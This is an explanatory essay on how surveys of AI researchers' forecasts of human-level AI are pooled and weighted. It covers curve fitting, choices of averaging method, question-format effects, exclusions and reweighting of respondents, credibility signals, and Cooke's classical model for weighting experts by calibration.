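The survey team has to combine thousands of forecasts into one curve. Equal weighting is the simplest rule for this, but the team must still choose how to fill in the years that respondents didn't mention, what kind of average to take, which versions of a question to combine and which answers to discard. In the 2023 ESPAI, some of these choices hardly affect the forecast date for HLMI, while others move it by more than fifteen years.

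### Fitting a curve to three points

Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to the three pairs of years and probabilities that each respondent gives for a milestone. The gamma distribution is a family of smooth curves that start at zero on the day of the survey and rise toward 100%. The probability that the milestone arrives within t years is

F(t) = 1/Γ(k) × ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

The number k sets the shape of the curve, and θ stretches or squeezes it along the time axis. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. Software searches for the k and θ that minimize the squared error

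Σ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))²

where pᵢ is the respondent's probability for tᵢ years and the sum runs over her three pairs.

For the researcher who gave 5, 20 and 50 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, a gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.7 gives about 10%, 51% and 89% at those years. The same curve gives a 30% chance of HLMI by 2035.

Her answers happen to suit the gamma distribution, but a curve with only two adjustable numbers can't pass through every possible set of three points. When it can't, minimizing the squared error tends to produce a curve that matches two of the points and misses the third badly. In an example from Adamczewski, a respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. The squared error counts this miss about the same as turning 50% into 60%, because both are off by about ten percentage points.

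Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead:

−Σ [pᵢ log F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − F(tᵢ))]

This rule penalizes turning 90% into 99.98% about 26 times as heavily as turning 50% into 60%. He also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points. He informally estimated that the original method fitted more than 15% of the answers extremely poorly. Neither change made much difference to the pooled forecast, though, so a reader who only wants the pooled date can ignore the choice of curve. The choice would matter for scoring individual respondents, because a bad fit could make a cautious forecaster look reckless.

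### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

The ESPAI's pooled curve is the plain average of the N individual curves at each year:

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] ÷ N

The headline date is the year in which F̄ reaches 50%. F̄ averages probabilities rather than dates because a few extreme answers can dominate an average of dates. Among respondents who supplied years for FAOL, the mean answer for a 50% chance was about 784,000 years. Some typed "never" or "infinity," which the analysts entered as 100 million years, and three such answers among roughly 390 people are enough to produce a mean of that size.

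The median avoids this problem. Analysts can take the median of respondents' probabilities for a given year or the median of their dates for a given probability, and Adamczewski found that the result is the same. If half of the respondents put the probability at 50% or more by 2070, then half of the 50% dates are 2070 or earlier.

A third method uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Analysts multiply the respondents' odds together, take the Nth root and convert the result back into a probability:

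pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × o_N)^(1/N), where o = p ÷ (1 − p)

For answers of 1% and 10%, the odds are 1/99 and 1/9. Their product is 1/891, whose square root is about 1/29.8, so the pooled probability is about 3.2%. Adamczewski compares this pair with answers of 0.1% and 10%.

| Two answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

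If one of two respondents answers 0.1% instead of 1%, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by two-thirds. This sensitivity is an advantage if the respondent had good reasons for her confidence and a drawback if she was overconfident.

Answers of 0% and 100% make the method unusable. The odds of a 0% answer are zero, so the product is zero regardless of the other answers. The odds of a 100% answer are infinite, and if a survey contains both, the result is undefined. Such answers are common. When the ESPAI asked for the probability of HLMI within ten years, at least 15% of respondents answered 0%. The curves fitted to many other respondents' answers are so close to 0 or 1 in most years that a computer rounds them to exactly 0 or 1.

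Analysts can avoid this by replacing extreme answers with a less extreme limit (winsorizing). But the limit then largely determines the result. If one person says 0% and another says 10%, a floor of 1% gives a pooled answer of 3.2%, and a floor of 0.1% gives 1.0%. Adamczewski therefore rejected the method for headline results, though he used it to show how strongly the ordinary mean discounts confident answers. For both HLMI and FAOL, the mean was close to a geometric mean of odds with answers limited to between 10% and 90%. He considers those limits quite extreme, especially as the survey asks people for their 10% and 90% dates.

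Five invented respondents show how the three methods differ over time.

| | By 2040 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 0% | 5% | 30% |
| Respondent B | 1% | 20% | 70% |
| Respondent C | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| Respondent D | 20% | 80% | 98% |
| Respondent E | 60% | 95% | 100% |
| Mean | 17% | 50% | 78% |
| Median | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0% | 50% | 100% |

All three methods give 2070 as the even-odds date but differ in the years around it. E alone raises the mean to 17% in 2040, and A lowers it to 78% in 2100. The median matches C throughout, so its curve is steeper and implies more confidence about the date. Adamczewski found this pattern in the 2023 data for HLMI, FAOL and all four single occupations, with the median starting below the mean and later overtaking it.

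The ESPAI's early dates show this effect. The pooled forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, four years after the survey. But the median respondent who supplied years gave a 10% chance within five years, and the median respondent who supplied probabilities gave a 10% chance within ten. The pooled date is earlier than both because a minority expected HLMI very soon. The 10% chance by 2027 is therefore an average across researchers, not the typical researcher's forecast.

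The mean is a sensible choice for a reader who thinks any respondent could be right and has no way to tell which. If she picked one at random and adopted that person's forecast, her expected probability would be the mean. The median suits a reader who wants to know what a typical respondent thinks, or who suspects that many extreme answers are mistakes. However, the median ignores how far the other answers are from the middle. If A, B and C kept their answers for 2040 while D and E both moved to 100%, the median would still be 5%.

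*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) combined answers in two ways. It asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of variables such as economic growth. The main results use the median answer for each percentile, which earlier work cited in the paper suggests may be more accurate. The paper also fitted a distribution to each person's answers and averaged the distributions, which shows disagreement better. For growth to 2030 if AI progresses rapidly, the economists' range from the 10th to the 90th percentile was 1.2% to 5.5% by the first method and 1.2% to 6.4% by the second.

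Adamczewski used the median in his own summary of the ESPAI but rated his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low." The survey data can't show which is better, because nobody yet knows when the milestones will arrive. Publishing both the mean and median curves takes little extra work, and a large gap between them shows that the distribution of respondents' answers is skewed.

### Seventeen years or thirty-four

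In 2023, the format of the question affected the result far more than the shape of the fitted curve did. Grace and colleagues report separate pooled results for the half of respondents who gave years and the half who gave probabilities. The curve for respondents who gave years reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, in 2040, while the curve for those who gave probabilities reached it after 34 years, in 2057. The combined curve, which weights the two formats equally, reached 50% after 24 years.

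The gap between the formats is larger than the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. It is still fairly clear that the date moved earlier, because both rounds used both formats and even the 34-year figure was shorter than the combined forecast from 2022. But the headline year depends on how many people got each format. If the organizers had sent the years format to three-quarters of the sample, the date would have been earlier, even though every respondent would still have counted equally.

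The effect also appears with nearer, more concrete milestones, such as the job of retail salesperson. Among respondents who gave probabilities for that job, the median for 2043 was 50%. Among those who gave years, about 85% expected a 50% chance by 2043.

Nobody has established the cause, but people may treat the years in the question as a hint about the plausible range. The HLMI question lists 10, 20 and 40 years, while the questions on tasks and occupations end at 50. The 40 was a mistake, which the organizers kept so that the rounds would stay comparable. A survey team could test the idea by showing some respondents 5, 10 and 20 years and others 20, 50 and 100. Both groups would give a probability for 20 years, and if the second group's was clearly lower, the list would be influencing people. The team would have a reason to prefer the format that supplies no years, or at least to vary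 the list.

### One date for tasks and occupations

Averaging the two question formats is uncontroversial, perhaps because few readers know that both exist. Adamczewski went further and merged the answers about tasks with those about occupations. AI Impacts posted his reanalysis in December 2024 with open-source code, so others can rerun it with different choices.

He pooled both sets of answers and took the median curve, which reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The original forecast, which covered only tasks and used the mean, reached those levels in 2031, 2047 and 2110. Adding the occupation answers delays the first two dates, as expected given how late respondents put FAOL, but the 80% date moves seven years earlier. That must come from the switch to the median, since adding later forecasts to an average can only delay its dates.

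More than twice as many people answered about tasks (1,714) as about occupations (774). To give the two questions equal weight, Adamczewski resampled the occupation answers, drawing from them repeatedly until there were as many as for tasks. Each person who answered about occupations therefore counted about 2.2 times as much as a person who answered about tasks.

This choice affects the result. Around 2050, the original pooled probabilities were about 50% for tasks and 20% for occupations. Weighting the two questions equally gives an average of 35%, while weighting each person equally gives (1,714 × 50% + 774 × 20%) ÷ 2,488, or about 41%. The occupations sample is smaller because of how the organizers divided the questions among respondents, which is not evidence that either wording is better. Resampling therefore seems the better option if one merges the answers at all.

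Adamczewski favors merging mainly because he expects one number to spread no matter what the researchers publish, and he thinks that offering two lets readers pick the one that fits their preconceptions. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither. The sample is tiny, and some authors may have had good reason to prefer the task question. But the survey's abstract states both dates, so most of the authors who gave only the task date had probably seen the later one and left it out.

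The ESPAI already merges the years and probabilities formats, which give dates that differ by a factor of two. He also argues that someone who objects in principle to averaging over different questions should object to that merging as well.

The two cases differ, though, because "how likely within 20 years?" and "how many years until 50%?" are plainly two ways of asking about the same curve, while it is disputed whether "every task" and "every occupation" describe the same event. A merged date also depends on which wordings the organizers included. If they had added a third question about every profession and it had produced late dates, the merged date would have been later even though nobody's opinion had changed.

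Merging also affects how much respondents appear to disagree. In Adamczewski's pool, the middle half of the forecasts runs from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Part of this range comes from differences between people and part from the wording they saw. He acknowledges that some would rather call expert opinion unstable than divided. Showing the range is still a clear improvement on the original charts, which shaded only a 95% confidence interval around the average. That interval is narrow because thousands of people took part, and a casual reader could mistake it for agreement.

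On balance, a survey team should report the two dates in the same sentence and at the same type size, and offer the merged date only to readers who insist on a single forecast. Either way, Adamczewski's advice to give two points on the curve instead of one is sound, because "unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103" is harder to misread than "2073."

### Who is left after the exclusions

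Equal weighting applies only to people whose answers are included in the final calculation. In the 2023 ESPAI, most of the researchers on the original list were not included.

| Stage | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Names collected from six publication venues | About 21,800 |
| Email address found | 20,066 |
| Email address working | 18,459 |
| Took part | 2,778 |
| Included in the HLMI forecast | 1,714 |

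The last step is harmless because the software assigned the HLMI question mostly at random. The choice of venues apparently made little difference. Grace and colleagues compared people who had published at the two original conferences with those who had published only at the four new venues. The two groups' HLMI dates differed by about three months and their FAOL dates by about six years, which is small compared with a forecast of 93 years.

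The largest group missing from the results is the 85% of people with working addresses who didn't take part. To see how they differed from respondents, the survey team looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

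Such gaps bias a forecast only if the missing people hold different views. Most of these traits showed no significant link with the dates people gave for HLMI. The exception was region, since respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. They made up about 39% of those who gave their region. If they, too, were 84% as likely as average to respond, they were about 46% of the people invited. Correcting for the missing seven percentage points would bring the HLMI date forward by roughly 0.07 × 11 years, or less than a year. This rough estimate suggests that uneven response by region isn't a serious problem for the survey. People who ignored the invitation may still differ from respondents in ways that public records don't show, such as their interest in the topic.

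The analysts also discarded answers that made no sense, in effect giving them a weight of zero. They removed 555 answers, from about 200 people, in which the probability of a milestone fell over time. Some of these people had apparently given a separate probability for each period instead of a cumulative one. This mistake can also produce answers that look plausible, such as 20%, 30% and 50%, when the person may mean cumulative probabilities of 20%, 50% and 100%. The analysts therefore removed another 117 answers that added up to 100%, from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere.

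The exclusions, including incomplete and non-numerical answers, come to at most 1,356 out of 17,793, or under 8%. Deciding what to exclude still required judgment. For example, the analysts kept "never" even though it isn't a number, because its meaning is clear. Deleting those answers would have removed the most skeptical people in the survey and made the pooled dates earlier.

None of the published rules compares a person's answers about different milestones, though the survey would allow it. For instance, the analysts could have looked for people who gave an earlier date for FAOL than for one of the individual occupations.

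### Checking answers and reweighting people

Karger and colleagues made such comparisons in their survey on AI's economic effects. Participants forecast economic growth overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. One of the three scenarios has to happen, so the overall forecast should lie within the range of the other three. For example, forecasts of 2%, 2.5% and 4% in the three scenarios are inconsistent with an overall forecast of 5%.

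The team ran seven checks like this and emailed the experts and superforecasters whose answers failed one, inviting them to revise. Some of the checks flagged answers that were only unusual, and participants could leave those as they were. The team deleted answers only if the overall forecast still lay outside the range. Inviting revisions is better than deleting answers straight away, because someone who makes a typing error may still have a useful opinion. Emailing people was practical because the group was small and well paid. 147 experts completed the survey, which took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. A survey with thousands of respondents could get much of the same benefit from a form that warns people as soon as they enter probabilities that fall over time.

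The checks and deletions changed the results only slightly. The economists' median forecast for growth in 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, and their overall forecast stayed at 2.5%. Members of the public had no chance to revise their answers, and the growth results exclude 140 of the 401. Even so, their median growth forecast for 2050 under rapid progress fell only from 5% to 4.5%.

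Non-response was a bigger concern. Only 3% of the 4,866 experts the team contacted completed the survey, compared with 70% of the superforecasters. The economists who took part were younger and more European than those on the invitation list. Only 26% had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57% of the list, and 35% were in North America, compared with 55%.

To correct for this, the team gave the economists unequal weights so that each group would count in proportion to its share of the list. For a single trait, the weight is simple:

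weight = share of the people invited ÷ share of the people who responded

An economist with more than 20 years of experience gets a weight of 57 ÷ 26, or about 2.2. One in North America gets 55 ÷ 35, or about 1.6. Adjusting for one trait disturbs the balance of the other, so the software alternates between them until both match, a method called raking. In the final sample of 69 economists, the largest weight was 13 times the smallest, and one economist held 6% of the total weight, about four times an equal share.

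The weights had a larger effect than the coherence checks on some questions and none on others.

| Economists' median forecast for 2050 | Equal weights | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Annual growth, rapid AI progress | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Labor force participation, overall | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| Labor force participation, rapid AI progress | 58.0% | 55.0% |

Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was about 62% at the time. Reweighting therefore increased the expected fall under rapid progress from four percentage points to seven. Karger and colleagues describe the overall effect of reweighting as minimal, and the shift is well within the economists' uncertainty. But the difference would matter to anyone reading the survey to learn about jobs.

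Both columns involve judgment. Equal weighting treats the economists who had time for an eight-hour survey as representative of those who didn't. The reweighted results depend on assuming that a senior American economist who took part thinks like the many who declined, and they rely heavily on a few individuals' answers. The team didn't reweight its AI experts because there were too few of them. With small samples, the safest course is to publish both sets of results, as this team did for its economists, so that readers can see which conclusions depend on the weights.

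## Judging credibility from credentials, field and reflection

Karger and colleagues reweighted their economists' responses to match the invitation list, not to favor those with better judgment. Until forecasts can be checked against outcomes, a team that wants to weight respondents by credibility has only indirect signs of it, such as citations, years in the field, employer, peer ratings, or how much thought respondents say they have given the question.

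A sign of credibility, such as a respondent's credentials, field or degree of reflection, improves the pooled date only if the people who have it give different dates and are also more accurate. AI surveys provide a fair amount of evidence on whether their dates differ, but the evidence on accuracy comes mostly from other fields.

### Citations, seniority and region

Using the 2016 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues estimated how each of several respondent characteristics was related to the number of years respondents forecast until a 50% chance of HLMI, holding the others constant. The table converts their estimates into multipliers, where 1 means no difference. The 95% ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

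| Characteristic | Years until HLMI multiplied by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| More citations (one standard deviation, log scale) | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.17 |
| More years since starting a PhD (one standard deviation) | 1.10 | 0.85 to 1.42 |
| Undergraduate degree from Europe rather than Asia | 1.68 | 1.10 to 2.56 |
| Undergraduate degree from North America rather than Asia | 2.86 | 1.90 to 4.30 |
| Asked for years rather than probabilities | 0.71 | 0.51 to 0.99 |

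Neither citations nor seniority had a clear effect, and the question's format had a larger estimated effect than either. If the citation estimate is correct, doubling the weight of the more-cited half of respondents would bring a date 45 years away forward by only about a year. In 2023, Grace and colleagues again found no significant effect of citations or time in the field, but they compared quarters of only 36 to 65 people each, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

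In the 2016 survey, forecasts varied widely with where respondents had earned their undergraduate degree. The pooled forecast reached 50% after 30 years for those with a degree from Asia and after 74 years for those with one from North America. But the gap varied by job. The two groups' dates for the job of truck driver were less than six months apart, and respondents with European degrees gave the earliest date for the job of AI researcher. The regional gap therefore doesn't seem to reflect general optimism about AI in one part of the world.

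Zhang and colleagues also found that people educated in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those educated in North America when they considered only demographic traits. Once they added survey features such as question format, the format was the only significant predictor.

Region is no evidence of credibility, since nobody has shown that people educated on one continent forecast AI better. It still matters because a weight based on something else, such as employer, could favor one region by accident. If a group makes up a share *s* of the sample and each member counts *w* times as much as other people, its new share is

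ws ÷ (ws + 1 − s)

In 2023, respondents educated in Asia gave dates for HLMI that were 11 years earlier than other respondents' dates. Tripling their weight would raise their share from 39% to 66% and make the pooled date about three years earlier (0.27 × 11).

Differences between technical fields have been small too. The machine-learning researchers surveyed in the 2016 paper gave even odds of HLMI by 2057, four years earlier than Walsh's AI experts and eight years earlier than his robotics experts. Walsh's milestone was less demanding, so the true gap between the fields may be somewhat wider.

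### People who say they have thought about it

The ESPAI asks respondents how much thought they have given to when HLMI will be developed. In 2023, only 7.6% answered "a great deal," almost the same as the 8% in 2016, even though ChatGPT had come out in between. A survey team might reasonably want to give more weight to the respondents who chose that answer.

Grace and colleagues don't report whether this 7.6% gave different dates from other respondents, but an example shows how much the weights could matter. Suppose this group put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 80%, while the whole sample averages 50%. Counting each of them four times would raise the pooled probability to about 56%. Because the group is so small, only extreme weights or extreme views would change the result much.

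The paper compares views on how HLMI would turn out, but its figures are hard to reconcile. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the social impacts gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The first group's median must therefore be above 10%, but another table gives a median of 5% both for people who had thought more and for those who had thought less. Unless the tables define the groups very differently, one of them is wrong. On a separate question about human extinction, the medians were 9% and 5% respectively. More thought seems to go with more worry, but it's unclear how strongly. As the paper points out, people may also think about the subject because they are worried.

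The answers are also vague. "A great deal" could mean one long weekend or ten years of work. Survey teams could ask for facts, such as how many hours a person has spent on the question and whether they have ever written down a forecast with reasons. To learn whether reflection changes people's dates, a team could pay a random half of its respondents to study the question for a day before answering. Worried people would then be no more likely, on average, to be in the group that studies, although the experiment wouldn't show whose dates were more accurate.

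### Whether status predicts accuracy elsewhere

In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested how well reputation predicts accuracy. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in health, biosecurity and ecology. After brief introductions, participants rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on factual questions from their field. They then answered five to ten of these questions, discussed their answers and, in most cases, revised them.

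People's self-ratings agreed closely with their peers' ratings of them (a correlation of 0.85), but neither helped much in identifying who was accurate. Across six workshops and two rounds of answers, none of the twelve correlations between peer rating and accuracy was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that qualifications, track record and experience are often poor guides to performance, and that the only way to identify accurate experts is to test them.

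That conclusion is a little too strong if it means that status carries no information. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so a correlation had to reach roughly 0.4 to 0.55 to be statistically significant. In nine of the twelve comparisons, people with higher ratings were slightly more accurate. Weighted by workshop size, the average correlation is about 0.18 in both rounds, so peer ratings account for around 3% of the variance in accuracy. In all but one workshop, the group's average answer after discussion was about as accurate as the highest-rated person's answer, or more accurate.

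Weighting respondents by peer ratings would probably not change the forecast date for HLMI much either, because the ratings rose with years of experience in all six workshops, and seniority has had little effect on forecasts of AI timelines.

Setting a low bar for respondents may be more useful than ranking them. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a test of 76 people on questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Title, age and type of employer made no clear difference to their performance, but the 54 who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't. This modestly supports the ESPAI's rule of inviting anyone with one recent paper and then treating them all alike.

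Formal training can matter when it covers the skill being tested. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, people with a relevant qualification diagnosed wounds more accurately, while work experience had no significant effect. There is no comparable qualification for predicting when HLMI will arrive.

Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang (2008) tested citations as weights more directly in *On the performance of social network and likelihood-based expert weighting schemes*, using seven panels of four to eight experts on the consequences of nuclear accidents. Each expert's weight depended on how many papers by the other panel members cited that expert. The score is calibration multiplied by a measure of how precise the pooled answers are, and higher is better. Neither method used the answers to the test questions to set the weights,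 so the comparison is fair.

| Panel | Citation weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dry deposition | 0.061 | 0.0003 |
| Wet deposition | 0.089 | 0.002 |
| Atmospheric dispersion | 0.124 | 0.064 |
| Animals in the food chain | 0.285 | 0.199 |
| Soil and plants | Below 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 |
| Internal radiation dose | 0.043 | 0.058 |
| Early health effects | 0.0005 | 0.015 |

Citation weights did better on four panels and worse on two, and both methods failed on the seventh. On the early-health panel, the expert with the best individual score had a citation weight of zero, while the expert ranked sixth of seven had about 30% of the total weight.

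Cooke and colleagues also tested leaving out the uncited experts from the start and weighting the rest equally. Calibration got worse on two of four panels, improved on one and stayed the same on the fourth. They concluded that citations aren't a sound basis for choosing experts.

Citations are probably a worse guide to AI timelines than these results suggest. The nuclear experts cited one another's work on roughly the subject of the questions, whereas a machine-learning researcher may have thousands of citations for a training method and never have studied how fast AI is improving. Burgman and colleagues also note that experience helps most when feedback is quick and clear, as it is for weather forecasters. Forecasters of HLMI have not yet had such feedback.

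### Choosing whom to ask

The choice of whom to survey can affect the forecast date far more than how their answers are weighted. In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) asked attendees when AGI would arrive. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. Fifty-nine leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related work agreed to have their answers published.

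The table compares the safety leaders' dates for a 50% chance with those of respondents to the 2023 ESPAI who supplied years. The ranges cover the middle 70% of ESPAI answers and the middle 50% of the safety leaders' answers.

| | ESPAI: every task | ESPAI: every occupation | Safety leaders: over 90% of roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2043 | 2093 | 2033 |
| Range | 2030 to 2073 | 2043 to 2223 | 2031 to 2036 |

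The latest date from any of the 59 was 2045. In the ESPAI, that would have been among the earlier answers for every occupation.

Part of this gap comes from when each group was asked and how the milestone was defined. The safety leaders answered more than two years later, after a lot of progress in AI, and their milestone left out the hardest tenth of roles, which can make a date decades earlier. Measuring how much of the gap is due to the people would require asking both groups the same question at the same time.

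Suppose a team pooled the safety leaders' answers with the 774 ESPAI answers on full automation, ignoring the differences in wording and timing. The ESPAI answers alone give a pooled probability of about 16% for 2045. Every safety leader gave at least 50%, so including them raises the result to at least 18% if each person counts equally, or at least 33% if each group does.

### Concern about AI, inside knowledge and money

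Giving safety leaders extra weight because they have thought about timelines for longer than most researchers may skew a survey toward early dates, since someone who expects AGI in a hundred years has little reason to make a career of preventing its dangers. Suppose 30% of researchers expect AGI by 2035 and the rest expect it much later. If 10% of the early group and 2% of the late group go into safety work, the early group will make up 68% of the safety field, even if neither group knows more than the other.

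In the survey, the safety leaders who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher probabilities of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). It may be stronger among researchers in general, because people with little concern about AI were unlikely to attend the summit. Good arguments for early dates would also draw people into the field, so the correlation doesn't show that the safety leaders are wrong. But people who read the same essays and go to the same events provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

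People who expect AI to work are more likely to study it, so sampling from machine-learning conferences introduces its own selection effect. The ESPAI's organizers could hide the survey's topic from the people they invited, but this couldn't remove the bias in who had entered the field.

Some staff at AI companies have seen models and internal results that outsiders haven't, but they may also own shares that gain value when investors expect powerful AI soon. They can also have the opposite incentive, for instance if their company wants to avoid regulation and so plays down what its models will be able to do.

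The 2023 ESPAI shows no significant link between working in industry and the date respondents gave for HLMI. This is weak evidence about the leading AI companies, because "industry" covers any firm that employs researchers, and industry staff were less likely to respond. Anthropic's employees did report a speedup from AI in their work well above METR's estimate. They may have had better tools or been too optimistic about their own company's product.

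A survey team that doubled the weight of AI company employees for their inside knowledge and halved it for their financial interest would be back at equal weighting. It would learn more by asking respondents where they work and whether they own shares in an AI company, then publishing each group's predicted dates separately. It could also check the employees' claims to inside knowledge by asking them about events that will become public within months.

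### Weights set by hand at Epoch AI

Some analysts simply decide how much they trust each source. Staff at Epoch AI did this for *Literature Review of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023). Each staff member judged how likely it was that each forecaster or group was well calibrated on this problem, and the review averaged their weights. These are the forecasts that rested on judgment rather than an explicit model:

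| Forecast | Average weight | Chance of transformative or general AI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, a team with strong results in forecasting contests | 0.40 | 60% |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting platform | 0.23 | 63% |
| Ajeya Cotra, who built one of the models in the review | 0.17 | 60% |
| Holden Karnofsky, who wrote a series of posts on AI forecasts | 0.12 | 44% |
| 2022 ESPAI | 0.08 | 40% |

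The 738 ESPAI researchers together got a fifth of the weight given to Samotsvety's eight forecasters. Cotra's forecast counted about 1,600 times as much as a single ESPAI respondent's. But the weights hardly changed the result, because most of the five forecasts were close together. The pooled chance by 2050 was 57%, and equal weights would have given about 53%.

The weights mattered more for the five explicit models, whose forecasts varied widely. Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which compares the computing power needed for AI with that of brains and evolution, gave a 47% chance by 2050. The "semi-informative priors" model, which relies mainly on how long AI research has gone on without success, gave 11%. The staff gave these two models average weights of 0.50 and 0.28. The pooled forecast for all five reached 50% in 2089. With equal weights, it would reach only about 44% by 2100.

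Staff members also disagreed about the weights. One gave the biological anchors model a weight of 0.83 and semi-informative priors 0.08, while another gave them 0.42 and 0.50. The models' pooled chance by 2050 would be about 41% using only the first person's weights and about 26% using only the second's. The review warns that the choice of pooling method affects its totals more than the weights do. It used a weighted average of probabilities for the models and a weighted geometric mean of odds for the judgments, so the 44-year gap between their median dates (2089 and 2045) is partly due to the difference in method.

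## Weighting respondents by their accuracy on test questions

Epoch AI's staff guessed how well calibrated each forecaster was. A survey team can instead measure calibration by asking respondents test questions whose answers the team knows or will soon learn. The best-known way to turn the results into weights is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Analysts have used it in more than a hundred expert panels, on subjects from volcanoes to food-borne disease.

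### Scoring an expert's answers

*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes the usual procedure. For each question, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. For example, she might say 40, 50 and 60 when asked what percentage of a benchmark's tasks the best AI model will solve by the end of the year.

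Her three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If her probabilities are right, then over many questions 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The model compares these expected shares with the actual ones:

statistic = 2M × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

Here M is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in interval i, and pᵢ is the expected share. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The statistic is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge.

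The expert's statistical accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance, so a higher score is better. This p-value comes from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, because the four shares must add up to 100%.

Here are two invented experts who each answered ten test questions.

| | Lowest interval | Second | Third | Highest | Statistic | Accuracy score |
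|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert A | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

For expert A, the calculation is 20 × [0.5 ln(0.5 ÷ 0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4 ÷ 0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1 ÷ 0.05)] = 1.50. Expert B is overconfident. Six of the ten true answers fell outside her 90% intervals, when she should have expected one. Someone whose intervals each had a 90% chance of containing the answer would miss six or more of ten about once in 7,000 tries.

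Ten questions are enough to identify a poor expert like B but not to rank the good ones. The highest possible score on ten questions is 0.83, because a score of 1 would require half an answer to fall in an interval. Even a perfectly calibrated expert has about a one-in-three chance of scoring above 0.5.

An expert's score can also fall when a middle value is exactly right, because the model counts the true answer as falling in the second interval. Hanea and Nane give an example of two experts with identical answers, except that one got four middle values exactly right. That expert scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83. They advise against reading much into such differences, but the model's weights are proportional to the scores, so the higher-scoring expert would get about twice as much weight.

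### Information, weights and the cutoff

An expert could be well calibrated by giving intervals so wide that they are useless. The information score rewards her for committing herself:

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ rᵢ)

This time rᵢ is the share of the question's whole range that interval i takes up. On a range from 0 to 100, the answers 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14, while the vaguer 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. The score also depends on where the middle answer falls within the 90% interval. Answers of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, despite their wider interval, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

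For quantities without natural limits, the range runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, widened if necessary to include the true answer, and then extended by 10% at each end. An expert's information score therefore depends on the rest of the panel, and one expert who gives extreme values can raise everyone else's score.

An expert's weight is proportional to her accuracy score multiplied by her average information score. Suppose B's information score is 2 and A's is 1. The products are 0.0036 for B and 0.68 for A, so B gets 0.0036 ÷ (0.0036 + 0.68), or about 0.5% of the weight. A high information score rarely makes up for a low accuracy score, because information scores in a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while accuracy scores differ by factors of thousands or more.

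The model also gives no weight to experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff. The cutoff is there so that an expert who answers a long series of questions can expect the highest score only if she states her true beliefs. The theory doesn't determine where the cutoff should be. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, lists three choices. Analysts can set the cutoff so low that everyone counts, set it at a conventional level such as 0.05, or try every possible level and keep the one that gives the pooled forecast the best score. The third choice typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

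The pooled forecast is then a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions, much like the ESPAI's average of individual curves. Analysts can use the same weights for every question, or recalculate them for each question using each expert's information score on that question alone. With the second method, an expert who gives a wide range because she knows little about a question counts for less on it.

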